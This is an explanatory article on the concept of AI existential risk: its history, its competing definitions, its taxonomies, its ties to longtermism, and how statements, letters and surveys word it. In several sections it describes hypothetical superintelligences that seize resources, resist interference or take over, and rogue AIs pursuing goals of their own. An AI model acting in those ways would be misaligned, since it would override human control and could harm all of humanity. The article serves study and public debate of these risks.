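# AI existential risk: what the term means, where it came from and why it is disputed

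## Where the phrase came from

AI existential risk (AI x-risk) is the risk that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or permanently destroy most of humanity's potential in some other way. The wording matters because people use the related terms "AI risk" and "AI safety" for anything from a biased hiring tool to human extinction, so someone who raises one of these concerns often gets a reply about the other.

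The worry is much older than the term. In June 1863 Samuel Butler, later a novelist, published *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to The Press of Christchurch, New Zealand, in which he predicted that machines would come to hold "the real supremacy over the world and its inhabitants". *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024), a history of the study of existential risk, treats the letter as the first mention of a catastrophe caused by autonomous machines. Butler expected humans to survive, though, kept by the machines as people keep horses and dogs, and "probably better off". A century later the statistician I. J. Good described a machine that could design better machines and so set off an "intelligence explosion". His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) held that "the survival of man" depended on building one early. It also called the machine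 the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good later changed his mind about survival. Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, found a biographical note of 1998 in which Good suspected that "survival" should read "extinction". Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, wrote in 1993 of the possible "physical extinction of the human race". *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), by Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, appeared under a warning that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology were "threatening to make humans an endangered species". None of these writers had a name for this kind of risk. The closest phrase in circulation was "existential threat", which began to spread during the Cold War and took off in the 1990s, according to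 Timelines' *Timeline of existential risk*.

### Bostrom's grid

The name came from Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher at Oxford. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, begins with how to measure the size of any risk, and uses three quantities. Scope is the size of the group at risk. Intensity is how badly each member of the group would fare, and probability is the best current subjective estimate that the bad outcome will happen. He leaves probability to one side and plots scope against intensity, which gives six cells with an example in five of them:

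| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Theft of a car | Fatal car crash |
| Local | Recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | X |

The X marks the global, terminal cell, and Bostrom calls the risks that belong there existential. A disaster is endurable if people can recover from it or find ways of coping with it, and terminal if it annihilates them or cripples them so irreversibly that they can no longer live anything like the life they aspire to. For a single person, he notes, a lifetime prison sentence would count as terminal, as death would. Applying the same idea to the whole species, he defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would annihilate "Earth-originating intelligent life" or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

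From the start, the term covered more than extinction, but it excluded catastrophes from which humanity could eventually recover. Bostrom classes a conventional world war, or a Nazi-style Reich that lasts a decade, as global but endurable.

Bostrom also counts a risk as existential if the knowledge available at the time left some probability of disaster, even if it later turns out that there was no danger. His first man-made example is the first detonation of an atomic bomb, which some people at the time feared might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have done so. He needs this subjective notion of risk because his category offers so few past cases to count. Societies learned to handle floods, epidemics and car accidents by trial and error, but a terminal global disaster would leave no chance to try again.

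Bostrom then sorts the possible disasters into four groups, whose names play on T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending with a whimper, not a bang. Bangs are sudden extinctions. Crunches leave people alive but permanently prevent them from reaching "posthumanity", his word for a society of technologically highly enhanced beings. In a shriek, some posthuman world arises, but it is a very narrow band of what was possible and desirable. In a whimper, a posthuman civilization gradually and irrevocably loses nearly everything people value.

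AI is fourth on Bostrom's list of bangs, under the heading "badly programmed superintelligence". It comes after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear holocaust, and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which humanity may unknowingly be living, and just before an engineered virus. Bostrom orders the list roughly by probability, though he offers the order more as a basis for discussion than as a firm claim. In an entry of a few sentences, he writes that the makers of the first superintelligence might by mistake give it goals that lead it to annihilate humankind, for instance by turning a subgoal into its supreme goal. In his example, someone asks it to solve a mathematical problem, and it converts all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

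Later writers quote that passage most, but Bostrom discusses machine intelligence in many other places in the paper. One shriek is a flawed superintelligence that takes over and carries out its faulty goals. In another, a small group of people controls the first superintelligence and imposes its own values on the future. Another begins with an "upload", a human mind copied onto a computer, which improves itself until nobody can compete with it. In a note on the crunches, Bostrom considers a superintelligence that holds humanity back indefinitely. He counts this as a shriek too, unless the machine is too limited to be a form of posthumanity itself. The appendix describes a whimper in which uploads and machine intelligences copy themselves almost instantly, evolve fast, and outcompete any being that spends resources on unproductive activities such as play.

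Bostrom considered a conventional war between humans and robots of roughly human ability, as seen in films, extremely improbable. He also recommended superintelligence as a remedy. He reasoned that humanity will have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that an early superintelligence could help to build defenses against destructive nanotechnology, whereas early nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. He thought it misguided to put the chance of existential disaster below 25%, a figure that covers every scenario in the paper, not AI alone.

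Beard and Torres date the field of existential risk studies from this paper and call its definition perhaps the most canonical so far. Earlier authors had mostly examined one threat at a time, with extinction or the collapse of civilization in mind. Bostrom grouped the threats under one heading and judged them all by the potential that would be lost.

### "X-risk" and "AI risk"

The abbreviation "x-risk" followed within a few years. The earliest example in Word Spy, an online dictionary of new words, is a headline of September 8, 2007, from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, announcing the transcript of a talk by Bostrom "on X-Risk and AI". Earlier uses may exist, since a headline writer is unlikely to have chosen a word that no reader knew. The x could come from the marked cell in the grid or, just as plausibly, from the sound of "existential". Word Spy defines x-risk as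 a danger that could lead to human extinction, which is narrower than Bostrom's definition.

By 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, had become the main author of the case that AI was an existential risk. He had founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, and Bostrom's paper refers readers to Yudkowsky's early work. On June 4, 2006, Yudkowsky sent several transhumanist and AI mailing lists a chapter for a book that Bostrom was co-editing (*Two draft papers*, Yudkowsky 2006). His subject line said it was about "AI and existential risk". Oxford University Press published the book, *Global Catastrophic Risks*, in 2008. *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (Yudkowsky 2008) takes up 38 pages of it, on a subject to which Bostrom had once given a paragraph.

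Most of the new material concerned mistakes people make in thinking about AI. Yudkowsky (2006) wrote in the draft's first sentence that the greatest danger is that people "conclude too early that they understand it". He argued that people ask what "AIs" will want as if all AIs shared a character, when possible minds differ far more than human minds do. In his view, nobody can or needs to predict how AI in general will behave. Engineers need to choose, from all the powerful systems they might build, one that they have solid reasons to expect will have good effects.

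One of Yudkowsky's examples drew an immediate protest from the computer scientist Bill Hibbard. Yudkowsky had taken up a 2001 proposal of Hibbard's and asked whether a superintelligence that had learned to value smiling human faces might tile the galaxy with microscopic pictures of smileys. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) answered that such a machine would have to be clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a face, and he accused Yudkowsky of a "preference for drama over reason". The objection weakens the example more than the argument, because a machine could tell the two apart and still pursue the one that its training had happened to reward. Bostrom later gave the name "orthogonality thesis" to the general claim that any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal.

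Hibbard's title is also a small piece of evidence that "AI risk" was a convenient short name before it was anyone's official term. He took the title from the name of Yudkowsky's file, AIRisk.pdf, and the address of Yudkowsky's own page for the chapter ends in "ai-risk".

They spread in a small circle. Yudkowsky remarked in the chapter that AI researchers found it daring enough to talk openly about human-level AI, so anything beyond it would seem "ridiculous and unnecessary". The people who did talk about AI beyond human level gathered around the Singularity Institute and, from 2009, around LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky started. The institute had set out to build a safe superintelligence itself but later turned to the dangers. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues give its aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from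 an intelligence explosion. In 2012 its director, Luke Muehlhauser, wrote a series for the forum called *AI Risk and Opportunity* and defined AI risk as "the risk of AI-caused extinction". Readers there could take "AI risk" to mean existential risk, but to everyone else the phrase could mean any harm from any program.

### The institutes

By then the study of existential risk had university offices and donors. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005 to study large questions about humanity's prospects, with advanced AI prominent among them. In 2011 the risk scholar Seth Baum founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), an American think tank that also works on hazards such as nuclear war. The philosopher Huw Price, the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn and the astronomer Martin Rees founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which opened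 at Cambridge in 2012. Rees had in 2003 placed Vinge and his fellow enthusiasts at or beyond the "visionary fringe". Tallinn also helped the physicist Max Tegmark and others start the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in the United States in 2014. A press report from that year, cited by Word Spy, put his giving to such research at about $500,000 a year. The effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their time and income, supplied further money and recruits.

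FHI closed in April 2024. By its own account, Oxford's philosophy faculty had barred it from hiring or raising funds from 2020 and then declined to renew its remaining contracts. CSER became part of a larger Cambridge body, the Institute for Technology and Humanity, and GCRI has stayed small. FLI began largely by funding research and bringing researchers together, and has since become a campaign group that presses governments to restrain the development of advanced AI.

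### 2014 and 2015

The idea reached a wide public with Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, published in the summer of 2014. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) summarizes the argument that Bostrom and others had made by then: AI will leap suddenly to a superintelligence able to dominate the world; almost any goal would lead it to seize resources and resist interference; so building one without great care would end in existential catastrophe. The example people remembered was a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which turns the Earth and its inhabitants into a paperclip factory.

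Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised the book. Musk tweeted that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and at MIT in October 2014 he said it was probably "our biggest existential threat". In December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". Neither man used Bostrom's term. Musk used the Cold War phrase and Hawking spoke of extinction, so the version of the idea that most people heard in those months left out the part about humanity's potential.

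The open letter that FLI published in January 2015 used milder language. It called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" while avoiding "potential pitfalls", and the word "existential" does not appear in it. Hawking and Musk signed it, as did many leading AI researchers, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. The mild wording probably helped, because researchers who would never have signed a prediction of doom could endorse a research program. Musk gave FLI $10 million to fund one. The specialist vocabulary still needed explaining. Word Spy quotes a 2015 report on a conference of effective altruists that introduces "existential risks, or X-risks" to its readers as something new.

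### From "AI risk" to "AI safety"

Over the next few years "AI safety" replaced "AI risk" as the name for the work, partly because the technology had changed. Burden describes a shift after 2014 from largely theoretical arguments about superintelligence to experiments, because deep learning, the training of large neural networks on large amounts of data, had given researchers real systems to study. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues at Google, OpenAI and two universities, shaped the work that followed. Its running example is an office cleaning robot that might knock over a vase to finish its job faster. The paper argues that researchers can study such accidents without invoking extreme scenarios, and that invoking them tends to make the discussion less precise.

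The change from "AI risk" to "AI safety" also made the subject more socially acceptable. "AI risk" names a fear, and in 2015 it was still associated with mailing lists about the Singularity. Engineers of bridges and aircraft already worked on safety, so a student could write a thesis on AI safety, and a company could set up a team for it without implying that its product might kill everyone. But the new term was less precise. It also covers a car that brakes for pedestrians, and once chatbots became mass products, companies applied "safety" to training that stops a model from insulting its users or explaining how to pick a lock.

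Some of the people whose concern had always been extinction wanted a name of their own again. One was "AI existential safety", which Burden defines as preventing AI from posing risks at least as morally significant as human extinction. Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, had used nearly the same wording in a 2020 essay, where he treated existential safety as an extreme special case of AI safety with problems of its own. From about 2022, Yudkowsky and others on Twitter took up a more exasperated name, "AI notkilleveryoneism". They had watched the meaning of "safety" broaden, and picked a word too ugly and literal for any company to borrow. Taken literally, it leaves out futures in which AI kills nobody but people permanently lose control of the world, which Bostrom's definition had covered since 2002.

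## What counts as an existential catastrophe

### Three definitions

Bostrom revised his 2002 definition in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), but it still covered both extinction and lost potential. Under the revised version, a risk is existential if it threatens the "premature extinction" of intelligent life that began on Earth, or a drastic and lasting loss of that life's "potential for desirable future development". The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves considers this probably the most-cited definition. Her paper *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023) explains that a definition needs the word "premature" because the universe will eventually run down, so humanity is certain to die out some day. The word "desirable" matters more, because nobody can apply the definition without a view about which futures are good.

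The 2013 paper also replaced the bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers with four plainer classes. They are defined in relation to "technological maturity", roughly the greatest productivity and control over nature that anyone could achieve. In human extinction, humanity dies out before reaching maturity. In permanent stagnation, people survive but never reach it. In flawed realization, they reach it in a form that wastes nearly everything it made possible. In subsequent ruination, they reach it with good prospects but later ruin them.

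Toby Ord, a colleague of Bostrom's at FHI, gives a shorter definition in *The precipice* (2020), where an existential catastrophe is "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He distinguishes three possible outcomes: a world without humans, a world without civilization, and an "unrecoverable dystopia", where civilization survives in a terrible form. The research group Convergence Analysis highlights two of Ord's clarifications. First, the destruction need not be total, so an outcome can qualify even if a remote chance of recovery remains. Second, an existential catastrophe need not look like a catastrophe while it happens. If humanity could do far better than it does today, then giving up technological progress forever would qualify. Ord compares this to parents who decide not to educate their child, which causes no immediate suffering but does lasting damage.

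A risk is also different from the catastrophe it might lead to, though people often use "existential risk" for both. Convergence Analysis cites a paper on engineered pandemics that gives each one a one in ten thousand chance "of causing an existential risk". Taken literally, this makes little sense, because any global pandemic carries some risk of extinction. The phrase presumably meant a one in ten thousand chance of extinction. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) lists four common meanings of "risk": an unwanted event, its cause, its probability, and its probability multiplied by the damage. Someone who says that AI "is an existential risk" means that it could cause a catastrophe, and a listener who disagrees may only be disputing how likely that is.

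### The trouble with "potential"

Both Bostrom and Ord rely on the word "potential", which Greaves shows is hard to define. If it means the best future that is still possible, which is the obvious reading, then almost nothing destroys potential, because almost nothing becomes strictly impossible. She notes that even after extinction, a quantum fluctuation could in principle reassemble humanity atom by atom. Her less exotic example is a world dictatorship that its subjects have a 1% chance of overthrowing. The best future remains possible, but the takeover is surely the kind of event the concept is meant to cover.

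Ord also considered measuring potential by how well things would go if humanity acted as well as it could. Greaves objects that this measure would not count permanent dictatorships as existential catastrophes either, because people fear them for the very reason that they do not expect humanity to act well under them.

She prefers to measure the loss in expected value, which is the average value of all the futures that might follow, with each one weighted by its probability. Write V for the expected value of humanity's future before some event, V_C for its expected value if the event happened, and V_X for its expected value if humanity went painlessly extinct at once. The event is an existential catastrophe if

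V − V_C > α (V − V_X)

where α is a large fraction. Greaves suggests 90% but thinks 50% would be reasonable too. To see how it works, suppose that a good future is worth 100, a permanent dictatorship 2 and extinction 0, and that everyone had been expecting the good future. After a takeover with a 1% chance of escape, expected value falls from 100 to about 3. That is a loss of 97%, so the takeover counts on either threshold.

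The formula must count only what an event causes, not what it reveals. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that secret AI technology has already made permanent, though its subjects still hope to overthrow it. When they learn the truth, their expectations collapse, but the catastrophe happened earlier, when the dictators took over.

A harder problem is that the formula uses extinction as its standard of comparison. Extinction is an enormous loss if the value of a future is the total well-being of everyone who ever lives in it. The loss is less clearly enormous if morality concerns only those who will exist whatever we do, or if preventing suffering matters much more than creating happiness. Some people think that other animals would be better off without humans. Greaves accepts that anyone who holds such a view would need a different standard.

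### Two neighboring terms

Global catastrophic risk (GCR) is a broader category than existential risk. Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković used the term loosely for risks of serious damage to human well-being on a global scale. An influenza pandemic that killed ten million people would be a global catastrophe, but not an existential one, because humanity would recover.

An s-risk is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, such as a future in which computers run trillions of conscious minds in misery. S-risks only partly overlap with existential risks. Extinction on its own is not an s-risk, because the dead do not suffer. Greaves also describes a case in which astronomical suffering leaves humanity's future intact. She imagines a sadist who creates and tortures more people this century than anyone expects to live after 2200, then dies, and life returns to normal. By her formula,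 this could be as bad as extinction. She would consider requiring permanence to exclude the case, mainly because nobody expects anything like it to happen.

### Five test cases

The definitions agree about the simplest AI disaster and diverge quickly after that.

| Case | Extinction only | Loss of potential (Bostrom, Ord) | What the verdict depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills everyone and leaves nothing of value | Yes | Yes | Whether humanity's future would have been good |
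| AI kills everyone, then builds a flourishing civilization | Yes | Possibly not | Whether the new beings' lives have value |
| Humans live comfortably but never regain control | No | Probably | How much self-government matters, and what the AIs do with their power |
| 90% of people die and the rest recover | No | No | Whether the recovery is real |
| An AI-backed dictatorship lasts forever | No | Yes, if it is bad enough | How far life falls short of what was possible |

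If an AI killed everyone and then built a flourishing civilization, that might not count as an existential catastrophe. Bostrom's phrase "Earth-originating intelligent life" can include machines. Ord's "humanity" can too, because he asks readers to include any new kinds of moral agents that humans create, in a passage quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity*. Greaves agrees that the replacement of humans need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided that the successors are intelligent and sentient, or fill the future with others whose lives go well. If they feel nothing and create nobody who does, it would be a catastrophe. Ord gives the deliberate replacement of humanity by machines incapable of feeling as an example of a dystopia that people might choose by mistake. So the answer could depend on whether certain machines are conscious,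 which nobody knows how to test. Even a favorable answer would apply only to the long run, since the AI would still have killed more than eight billion people.

The 90% case has the opposite problem, because it would kill about seven and a half billion people, by far the worst event in history, and still not count as an existential catastrophe. That classification also depends on knowing that the survivors eventually recovered. If they had only a 5% chance of rebuilding, then under Greaves's formula the disaster could count as an existential catastrophe at the time, even if they later recovered. Their recovery would be what Ord and the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt call an "existential eucatastrophe", an event that raises the expected value of the future as much as a catastrophe lowers it.

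People mostly disagree about how bad the dictatorship would have to be to count as an existential catastrophe. Greaves's example is a regime under which most future people live in very poor conditions. In Bostrom's "shriek" scenario, where a small group has the first superintelligence, whether the outcome counts depends on what the group values. A mild but permanent autocracy is a difficult case for anyone who values both welfare and freedom, and the case in which humans lose control but live comfortably is even harder.

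### How people could lose control slowly

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control to AI without machines seizing it, as happens in most stories about AI. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people tolerably well because people deliberately steer them, by voting and choosing what to buy, and, less visibly, because these systems cannot run without people. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labor, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Governments need taxpayers, officials, and soldiers who might refuse an order.

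If AI does all this work better and more cheaply, people are no longer needed. A company that insists on human managers loses business to one that does not, and countries face the same pressure from their rivals. The changes reinforce each other, because companies that profit from automation can use the money to influence laws and public opinion. Remedies can also backfire. For example, a state that taxes AI companies and supports its citizens keeps them fed, but leaves them dependent on a state that no longer needs them. People as a whole could lose their influence in this way even if every AI system did what its owner asked.

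Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people remain rich, perhaps richer than today, but their share of decisions shrinks toward zero. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people can no longer afford necessities, and extinction becomes possible. Kulveit and colleagues consider even relative disempowerment an enormous loss of human potential. Someone who cares only about welfare might disagree, especially if the AI systems used their power well.

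Their best historical evidence is the "rentier state", a government that lives on oil or similar revenue, needs less from its citizens, and often listens to them less. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one, so this pressure can be resisted. The claim that the loss would be permanent needs further support. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) treat permanent disempowerment as an endpoint separate from extinction and irreversible collapse, and they insist that delegation alone does not establish it. People often delegate decisions while keeping ways to take them back, so anyone arguing that disempowerment would be permanent must show how every realistic way of doing so would close.

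Kasirzadeh draws a related distinction between two routes to existential catastrophe. On the "decisive" hypothesis, it comes through an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by a superintelligence. On the "accumulative" hypothesis, smaller harms build up until society is so fragile that a modest shock causes an irreversible collapse. She illustrates the second route with a scenario set in 2040. Deepfakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible, hackers use household devices in attacks on power grids, surveillance has spread through democracies, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Society could survive any one of these, but perhaps not all of them together. Unlike the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which the world could keep getting richer, hers ends in collapse.

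*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes both accounts and identifies an assumption they share, that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose control. This seems a bigger problem for Kasirzadeh, because a society with failing power grids and markets would struggle to keep building data centers. Her account does have the advantage of connecting existential risk with problems that people usually treat separately. If the accumulative hypothesis is right, work on disinformation or surveillance can also be work on existential risk.

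### Should the term mean extinction only?

A simpler definition would avoid most of the hard cases. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) found that both critics and proponents switch between "extreme", "catastrophic" and "existential" without saying whether the terms differ in meaning. The paper acknowledges that philosophers use "existential" more broadly, but proposes that "existential risk" should primarily mean the risk of human extinction, because the current debate is mostly about extinction.

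There are good reasons to support the proposal. People can recognize extinction without first agreeing on a theory of value, and it is what most people already take "existential" to mean. The mathematician Timothy Gowers already writes this way. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), he uses "x-risk" to mean only extinction by AI.

Still, the debate is less uniform than Swoboda and colleagues suggest. They read Joseph Carlsmith's work on power-seeking AI, one of their examples, as being about disempowerment that leads to extinction. But Carlsmith's 2022 report centers on the permanent disempowerment of humanity, and argues separately that this would be an existential catastrophe. Kulveit and colleagues also use the term for disempowerment.

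The stronger argument for the broad meaning is practical. English already has the word "extinction", and Convergence Analysis advises people to use it whenever that is what they mean. If "existential" meant the same thing, there would be no common word for the wider group of outcomes that includes permanent dictatorship and permanent disempowerment. It is useful to consider these outcomes together because a measure against one can make another more likely. A world government strong enough to stop anyone from building dangerous AI might also be strong enough to stay in power permanently. Greaves has some sympathy with the complaint that many of these outcomes are not obviously about existence, but she replies that this is a reason to find a better word, and that the broader concept would still need a definition. Until someone finds that word, the broad definition is worth keeping, provided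 that writers say "extinction" when they mean extinction.

### Dividing AI risk by cause

People also classify AI risks by cause. In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe objected to the usual division into misuse, where somebody uses AI to do harm, and accidents, where a system does unintended harm. They argued that both categories focus on the last step before the damage, and added structural risk, which comes from how AI changes people's incentives. If AI made it easy to find nuclear submarines, for example, a country that feared losing its deterrent might strike sooner in a crisis, though nobody had misused the technology and no system had failed.

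*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, divides these risks into four categories: malicious use, an AI race between companies or countries, careless organizations, and rogue AIs that pursue goals of their own. Swoboda and colleagues use two, one for accidents and misuse and one for rogue AI. Their first category therefore includes both a terrorist with an engineered virus and a careless laboratory, although the precautions against them are quite different.

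Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, classify "omnicide", the killing of all or almost all humans, by whether states, other institutions, individuals, the AI itself or no one intended it. Every possible omnicide fits at least one of these five categories. In their unintentional story, robots come to dominate the economy and the electorate, solar panels replace farmland, and most people starve. This is close to what Kulveit and colleagues call absolute disempowerment. In their story about states, countries program drone fleets to retaliate automatically when a rival crosses a line, and each retaliation triggers another.

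The scheme is complete because it covers a narrow range of outcomes, leaving out permanent dictatorship, comfortable disempowerment and even extinction through falling birth rates. It also defines intent broadly. If somebody means to kill only some people and nearly everyone dies, Critch and Tsimerman class the result as intentional, as courts do when a murderer's bullet hits a bystander. An automated war that nobody wanted to become global therefore counts as intentional, though Zwetsloot and Dafoe would probably call it a structural failure.

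### Does the concept need longtermism?

The concept of existential risk developed alongside longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom estimated that the local supercluster of galaxies could support about 10^23 biological humans at a time, so every second of delay in settling it would lose about 10^14 potential lives. He still concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than speed, because the resources will last for billions of years. Delay wastes only a tiny share of them, whereas an existential catastrophe wastes nearly all. On a utilitarian count, he argued, reducing existential risk by a single percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. His definition also takes future people into account. Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, points out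 that the 2008 version of the grid describes existential risks as "transgenerational", meaning that they affect every generation that could ever exist.

Many people find such numbers unpersuasive, and several writers have argued that the case for reducing the risk doesn't need them. In a 2021 interview on the podcast of the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, the researcher Carl Shulman used ordinary cost-benefit analysis. If the US government will pay up to $4 million to save an American life, and the chance of extinction this century is one in six (Ord's estimate for all causes), then cutting that chance by a relative 1% would be worth about $2.2 trillion for the American lives alone. The blogger Scott Alexander argued in 2022 that longtermists and people worried about dying in the next few decades should mostly want the same things, and that the worry about dying is much easier to explain.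 Neel Nanda, an AI researcher, wrote the same year that a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe within his lifetime was enough to justify working on it.

Gowers wrote that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. He was writing about the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which Tsimerman set up after winning a Fields Medal in 2026 and leaving mathematical research. The estimate counts only the roughly 8.3 billion people alive today (0.001 × 8.3 billion = 8.3 million). It is correct only if he meant 0.1 percentage points, for instance a fall from 10% to 9.9%. A relative reduction of 0.1% in a 10% risk would save an expected 830,000 lives.

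The case for preventing extinction by AI does not need longtermism, but the boundary of the concept is harder to justify without it. For someone who counts only present lives, a disaster that kills 90% of people is nine tenths as bad as extinction, and there is little reason to put the two in different categories. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that the difference between a war that kills 99% of humanity and one that kills everyone is far greater than the difference between peace and the war that kills 99%. He was thinking of everyone who would never be born. A person can share some of his concern without being a longtermist, since many people want humanity to continue for reasons unrelated to total future welfare. But counting present lives does not explain why comfortable disempowerment belongs in the category, because it could happen without killing anyone.

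## How statements, surveys and laws word the risk

### The statement of 2023

Public warnings about AI have mostly avoided these boundary problems, either by mentioning only extinction or by not specifying an outcome. The best known is a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published on May 30, 2023. The first half of the sentence calls for the world to make reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" a priority, and the second half ranks that risk with other dangers to whole societies, naming pandemics and nuclear war.

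More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed the statement by the day of its release, according to *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023). They included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award for their work on neural networks. Yann LeCun of Meta, who shared the award with them, did not sign, and neither did Meta's leaders.

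Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that he wanted a text that experts could sign even if they disagreed about the specific dangers or what to do about them. He thought a "menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message. He could learn from FLI's March 2023 letter, which asked for a six-month pause in training the largest models. More than 1,000 people signed it, but few of them worked at the leading AI companies. According to the preamble to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a succinct statement was meant to make that easier and to show how many experts and public figures shared the concern.

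The sentence gives no probability, date, cause or remedy. Someone who thinks extinction has a 1% chance over several centuries and someone who expects it within ten years can both sign it. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, whose "accumulative" route to catastrophe involves no superintelligence, signed alongside people whose main fear is superintelligence. An executive could sign and go on building the technology, because the sentence contains no call to stop.

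The Center for AI Safety's statement specifies the outcome as extinction. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) quotes Hendrycks listing "disempowerment" with misinformation and malicious use as an immediate risk, separate from the threat that future AIs might pose to human existence. He was evidently using the word for something much milder than a permanent loss of control over the future. But even the word "extinction" did not settle what signers were agreeing to. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed, and two days later explained that he doesn't believe AI could cause human extinction. He wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he "should have focused on the word 'extinction'", but had looked at the comparison and thought that AI belonged in the same category as pandemics and nuclear weapons.

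His mistake is understandable, because most pandemics and many nuclear wars would be global catastrophes from which humanity recovered, so the second half of the sentence suggests a smaller disaster than the first. The signatures are good evidence that many leading researchers took the danger seriously in 2023, but weaker evidence of what each of them thought the danger was.

### The letters of 2025 and 2026

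FLI's next major statement, the *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025), calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that the work can go ahead "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. The risks appear only in the preamble, which lists concerns ranging from economic obsolescence and disempowerment to lost freedoms and "even potential human extinction".

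Someone could therefore sign because they think nobody has yet shown superintelligence to be safe, or because they think the public should have a say, without believing that extinction is likely or even possible. This helped to attract people from far outside computer science, including Prince Harry. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) lists 134,015 signatures, but that figure isn't comparable with the 350 from 2023 because FLI invited the general public to sign.

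In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It warns that automating AI research, which the companies believe could happen soon, could accelerate progress "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". It doesn't mention extinction or superintelligence. The signers ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow such progress deliberately, but they don't ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford, a policy specialist who had talked to many of them, told Fortune (2026) that "they don't want a pause".

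The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatures a day after the letter's release. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. Signers made up about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's, by a rough count that took company sizes from LinkedIn. akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list on July 28, and 267 of the 1,134 people on it had withheld their names.

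The wording was broad enough for people with different views to sign. Dean Ball of OpenAI wrote that he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but that it would be negligent to have no plan for one. His colleague Leo Gao wrote that the world was in "a deadly race" and that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down".

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the successor to Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, objected to this breadth, especially to the phrase "emerging risks". He argued that readers would take it to mean the security failures that companies already struggle with, while some signers meant machines that crowd humanity off the planet. Mowshowitz agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate but defended it, because a more explicit letter would have had fewer and less important signers. Both are probably right. Lawmakers can learn from the letter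 alone that the people building these systems want a way to slow down, but not that some of them fear AI could kill everyone.

### Turning the term into a survey question

A survey has to define the outcome more exactly than a petition does. The most widely quoted figures come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences since 2016. In October 2023 it received answers from 2,778 of them. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the results and was published in a journal two years later. AI Impacts asked about the worst outcomes in two ways.

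All respondents first answered a general question, which asked them to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% among five long-run results for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each person then received one of three more direct questions. The basic version asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A second version added human inability to control advanced AI systems as the cause, and a third added a deadline of 100 years.

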